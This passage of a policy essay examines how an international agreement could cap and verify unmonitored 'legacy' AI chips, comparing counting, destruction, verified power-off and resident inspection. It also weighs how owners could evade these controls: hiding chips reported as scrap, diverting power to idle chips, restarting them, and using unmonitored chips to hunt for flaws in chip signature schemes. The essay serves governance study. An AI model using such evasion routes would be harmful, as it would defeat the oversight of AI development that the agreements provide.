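The third premise is open to two objections. The first is that attestation never proved what trusted chips were doing either. However, genuine firmware could keep a log of the chip's work, and Baker and colleagues think built-in features of this kind could eventually reveal more than any other method. A forged report would make the log worthless. The second objection is that proof may soon be possible for old chips too. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around such devices until research has advanced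 substantially. The premise is probably true today but could be false within a few years.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The cap calculation treats a large training run as the danger, but owners can also use legacy chips to run existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer this way. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models took about 60 hours to find a serious weakness in a signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. A limit on training would not prevent work like this. A safe number of chips is also much harder to calculate for such work, because the danger depends more on the model and the task than on the number of operations.

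Unproved use is easier to tolerate if the agreement has a modest aim. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but could still carry them out. He calls this warning system a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI can do. Some unmonitored computing would make the warnings less complete without defeating their purpose. But if the aim is instead to prevent anyone from ever building a certain kind of AI, the fourth premise probably fails.

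A separate cap does not make a rival any weaker. Chips from both tiers can contribute to the same project, so a government that fears a rival's total computing power still has to add the tiers together. But separate totals show how much of the uncertainty comes from each tier. Suppose inspectors know a party's trusted fleet of 1,000 million TPP to within 1 percent and its legacy fleet of 900 million TPP to within 20 percent. A single total could be wrong by 190 million TPP, and a party accused of exceeding the limit could blame the uncertainty. With two totals, the parties would know the trusted one to within 10 million TPP. They could also lower the legacy cap every year without renegotiating the limit on trusted chips.

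### Four alternatives

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, and they apply only to declared chips.

| Option | Assurance | Main cost | Intrusiveness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped legacy tier | Type and number, but not use | Regular counts | Moderate, during visits | Months |
| Destruction | Permanent | The chips and the work they would have done | High but brief | Months, plus years to replace the chips |
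| Verified power-off | High while monitoring lasts | The lost work, while the chips age | Low, because idle chips reveal little | Weeks |
| Inspectors, cameras and sensors | Location at first, use later | Skilled staff, equipment and analysis | High and continuous | Immediate for visits, years for proof of use |
| Common cap with a penalty weight | Same as the tier | Same as the tier | Same as the tier | Months, plus a dispute over the weight |

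Destruction is the only option that keeps working if the agreement collapses. The draft by Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working ones until a monitoring body certified their destruction. Owners could not sell the parts, and could destroy chips only under supervision. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as scrap and hide them.

Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring to destruction because they think inspectors can track the chips and verify their use. Their argument assumes continuous on-site monitoring. Destruction looks better when the alternative is a tier that inspectors visit only to count chips. The greatest risk of destruction is that one party destroys its chips while another secretly keeps some, and the first party could not undo the loss.

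Under Article VII of the same draft, if the monitoring body decides that it cannot be sufficiently sure that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must turn the hardware off. Inspectors, or another method the body has approved, must continually confirm that it stays off. Scher and colleagues think current chips would probably need to be either switched off in this way or continuously monitored on site until better technology is ready. Their draft therefore does not allow a tier of running chips whose use nobody verifies.

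Checking that chips are off is much easier than finding out what running chips are doing. In the earlier example, Party A's 120,000 A100s and 20,000 H100s would draw about 62 megawatts at full load. If inspectors limited the supply to 100 kilowatts, enough for lights and cameras, an owner who secretly diverted all of it could run only about 140 H100s. Those chips would need about 200 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for new models. Inspectors would also have to watch for generators and for chips leaving the building.

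Owners can turn switched-off chips back on, and a government planning a breakout might do so within days unless the parties had stored essential parts, such as power supplies, somewhere else. A chip that stays idle for two years may also lose a large part of its useful life, so owners would press their governments to let them restart the chips while they still had some value.

Close monitoring lets the chips keep working. Article VII lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Owners might also have to declare their workloads, and the monitoring body could rerun some of them to check. This kind of permanent presence has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and that the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in use.

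Staff could be a bigger problem than equipment. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying two resident inspectors at each of 50 data centers would cost at most $13 million a year at the inspectors' rate, but $50 million to $300 million at the engineers' rate. A technician can count chips for the legacy tier, but judging whether a computing job is prohibited training may require an engineer.

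The last alternative is a common cap under which each legacy chip counts for more than a trusted one of the same speed. The weight could reflect the share of each kind that a party could misuse before anyone stopped it. If a party could misuse half of its legacy chips but only a tenth of its trusted ones, legacy chips should count five times as much. If the parties could tolerate 200,000 misused H100-equivalents, a party could then have 2 million trusted H100-equivalents, 400,000 legacy ones, or a mixture such as 1 million trusted and 200,000 legacy.

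This would track the danger more closely than two separate caps, because a party with few legacy chips could keep more trusted ones, but nobody could measure the two shares. If a party could actually misuse three-quarters of its legacy chips, a fleet of 400,000 would let it misuse 300,000, which is 50% more than the parties thought they could tolerate.

A chip agreement could limit this error by capping legacy chips separately as well as weighting them in a common total. START I similarly set a lower cap for warheads on mobile missiles within its overall limit. With a legacy cap of 100,000, the same mistake would add only 25,000 misused chips. That seems safer than relying on the weight alone, though negotiators would have to agree on one more number.

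The parties could also combine these options by destroying broken and surplus chips, switching off those whose owners could do without them, and stationing inspectors at the largest clusters. The legacy tier would then cover only the remaining chips, in clusters too small to justify a permanent inspector. A smaller tier would be easier to tolerate, since its purpose would be to avoid guarding every small site.

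### Who would gain from the tier

Some owners would value legacy chips because nobody monitors what the chips are used for. A company with trade secrets or a military laboratory might prefer an H100 in the legacy tier to a faster trusted chip. If old chips resold for much more than their speed and memory justified, buyers would probably be paying for privacy, and the parties would have reason to inspect more often or lower the cap sooner. The parties could also make legacy chips less useful for training by slowing the connections between them, which Article VII would allow.

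The tier would affect the parties differently. Suppose the B200 turns out to have a secure key after all. Party A's whole fleet, worth 58,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, would be legacy chips. Party B would have 30,000 legacy H100s and 20,000 trusted B200s, worth another 45,600 H100-equivalents. Under three different rules, they could keep running:

| Rule for legacy chips | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
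| No restriction | 58,000 | 75,600 |
| Legacy cap of 40,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 75,600 |
| All legacy chips switched off | 0 | 45,600 |

Party A would lose almost a third of its computing power under the cap, while Party B would lose nothing. Party A would still prefer the cap to a rule that switched off its whole fleet. Party B might prefer the stricter rule, even though it would lose 30,000 H100s, because Party A would have nothing left. A tier therefore helps the party with the older fleet only if the realistic alternative is stricter.

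Party A's position would also depend on whether it could buy trusted chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved. US export controls currently restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, so an agreement that required China to retire old chips would probably have to relax those controls. Even then, a government might not want trusted chips designed by its rival's companies, because it might see them as a greater risk to its secrets than old chips it has used for years. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

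### Private owners, resale and countries outside the agreement

Companies that own legacy chips might challenge the limits in court. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave chips in private ownership. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take property if necessary under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay compensation.

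A national cap would also force each government to decide which of its companies could keep their chips. The government could divide the allowance in proportion to what each company already owned, which would reward those that had bought the most, or auction it, which would favor the richest. Companies might also trade their allowances. The other parties would care only about the national total, but a government would find it harder to lower the cap if it had let the allowances become valuable property.

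Resale inside a country would change only the chips' location. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of AI chips, and inspectors could watch the move. The greater danger is that owners would meet the cap by selling their surplus to countries outside the agreement. If Party A had to give up 18,000 H100-equivalents and sold them all to such countries, its total would fall, but the world would have just as many legacy chips and inspectors could no longer visit them. Their draft agreement would normally block such sales. An agreement with a legacy tier should go further and keep counting surplus chips in a party's total until inspectors have seen them destroyed or seen them arrive in another party's tier.

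Renting would be harder to control in a legacy tier. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in member countries because inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. Nobody would monitor the use of legacy chips, so a government that had refused to join could rent thousands of H100s and do work that members had promised to prevent. The simplest answer would be to ban renting legacy chips to customers outside the agreement, although a customer could still rent through a company in a member country.

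A country that never joined would have no cap. That matters little if it has few chips, but members would hesitate to retire theirs while an outsider kept many. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly all other countries by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. Access to new chips is a weaker reward for a government that already has many old ones.

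### Trusted chips that lose their status

Post-quantum signatures are supposed to keep future chips out of the legacy tier, but mathematicians may find weaknesses in those too. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for more post-quantum signature schemes. One candidate, HAWK, had reached the third round of review when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points in many dimensions that the scheme is based on. Researchers had already proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK.

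The attack makes a HAWK key only as strong as a key half its length. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The work cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

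Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no chip lost its proof of identity. But if a manufacturer had fused small HAWK keys into a generation of accelerators, those chips would have become legacy chips that day, and the attacker would not have needed a quantum computer.

A government that found such a weakness could also keep it secret, whereas Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public in July. A party could use its legacy chips, whose work nobody would be monitoring, to run AI models that search for weaknesses in the trusted chips' signatures.

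ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST standardized in 2024, is in a stronger position. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems that schemes like ML-DSA rely on. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the 21 cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found that breaking ML-DSA this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version.

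Designers strengthen ML-DSA by adding more mathematical components of a fixed size. The new algorithm would matter more if they enlarged each component instead. Still, CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and cannot say whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break ML-DSA. Anthropic is now less confident that lattices with this kind of structure will remain secure in the long term.

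CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. Chipmakers can follow the first two more easily than the third. They could fuse keys for two different schemes into each chip and have it sign every report with both. Suppose each scheme has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. Over five years, a chip with one key would have about a 23 percent chance of losing its trusted status. With two keys, the chance that both would fail is about 5 percent if the failures are independent. A single mathematical advance could break both, so the schemes should have as little in common as possible.

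The parties would therefore need rules for legacy chips even after the last H100 had worn out. The standing cap could fall to zero, but the agreement should keep the procedure for declaring chips whose signatures fail and giving their owners time to replace them.

### What governments would accept

In 2023, Baker used nuclear history to argue that governments could manage the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements. Governments had already accepted inspections near secret equipment and had told rivals where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker thought an incomplete verification system for AI could likewise set precedents for a stronger one.

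This history favors a legacy tier as a first step, but Baker's reassurance depended on having in place both secure methods for checking mechanisms built into the chips and legal authority to close gaps quickly. Legacy chips lack trustworthy built-in mechanisms, so by 2025 Baker and colleagues had added methods that do not depend on the chips, including external devices, employee interviews and whistleblower protection. Interviews could begin before new devices are ready, but their effectiveness depends on how well the people involved can lie.

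Wan, Miars and colleagues later studied why some treaties got stronger inspections than others. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers very dangerous weapons, scored about 19. They conclude that START I and similar treaties scored high because both sides had equal incentive and ability to demand strict verification. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these two treaties is large.

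Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reports and automatic triggers than on deep access to systems, which they think would be harder to justify. A legacy tier fits this prediction because it requires declarations and counts but no access to models or data. The tier may not be symmetric, though, because Party A, with its old fleet, would have more to show inspectors there than Party B. Party A might demand closer monitoring of Party B's trusted chips in return.

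Some governments might also hesitate to accuse a powerful country of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that governments have tended not to request special inspections of suspected violators that a great power protects. They propose that abnormal monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. In a legacy tier, the trigger could be a mismatch between the number of chips declared and the number counted, so no government would have to make an accusation.

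Daley is less confident than Baker that better verification makes agreement easier. He argues that the access needed to catch cheating also exposes secrets. Power readings and reports from chips could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, especially if an AI system combines them with other data. The inspected government would restrict access to prevent this. The other side's domestic opponents could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. Daley's argument rests on cases and reasoning rather than measurements, so it cannot show how often this cycle would prevent an agreement.

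One of his examples is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

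A legacy tier would also leave largely unanswered the hardest question, which is what the chips are doing. But it would at least limit the number of chips, whereas the 1963 treaty did not limit the number of underground tests. The information the tier required would also be fairly safe to share. A count of H100s reveals less about a laboratory's work than a continuous record of their power consumption, though a rival could still learn from the count how much computing power the country has.

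The tier's political weakness is that it puts a number on the remaining doubt. Daley wants negotiators to make such doubt explicit so that opponents cannot keep raising the standard. But opponents could also cite the number and complain that the agreement lets a rival run 40,000 H100s without supervision. Supporters would have to explain why no available agreement would reduce that number to zero on acceptable terms. If they responded by adding sensors to the legacy chips, they could start the cycle that Daley describes.

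Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle on their positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he thinks AI negotiators will need much shorter cycles of development and testing. Inspectors could test the counting part of a legacy tier now, because counting needs no new device. Two governments could each open one old data center, let the other count the chips and test a sample, and then compare how many errors the inspectors found with how much they learned about the owner's work.
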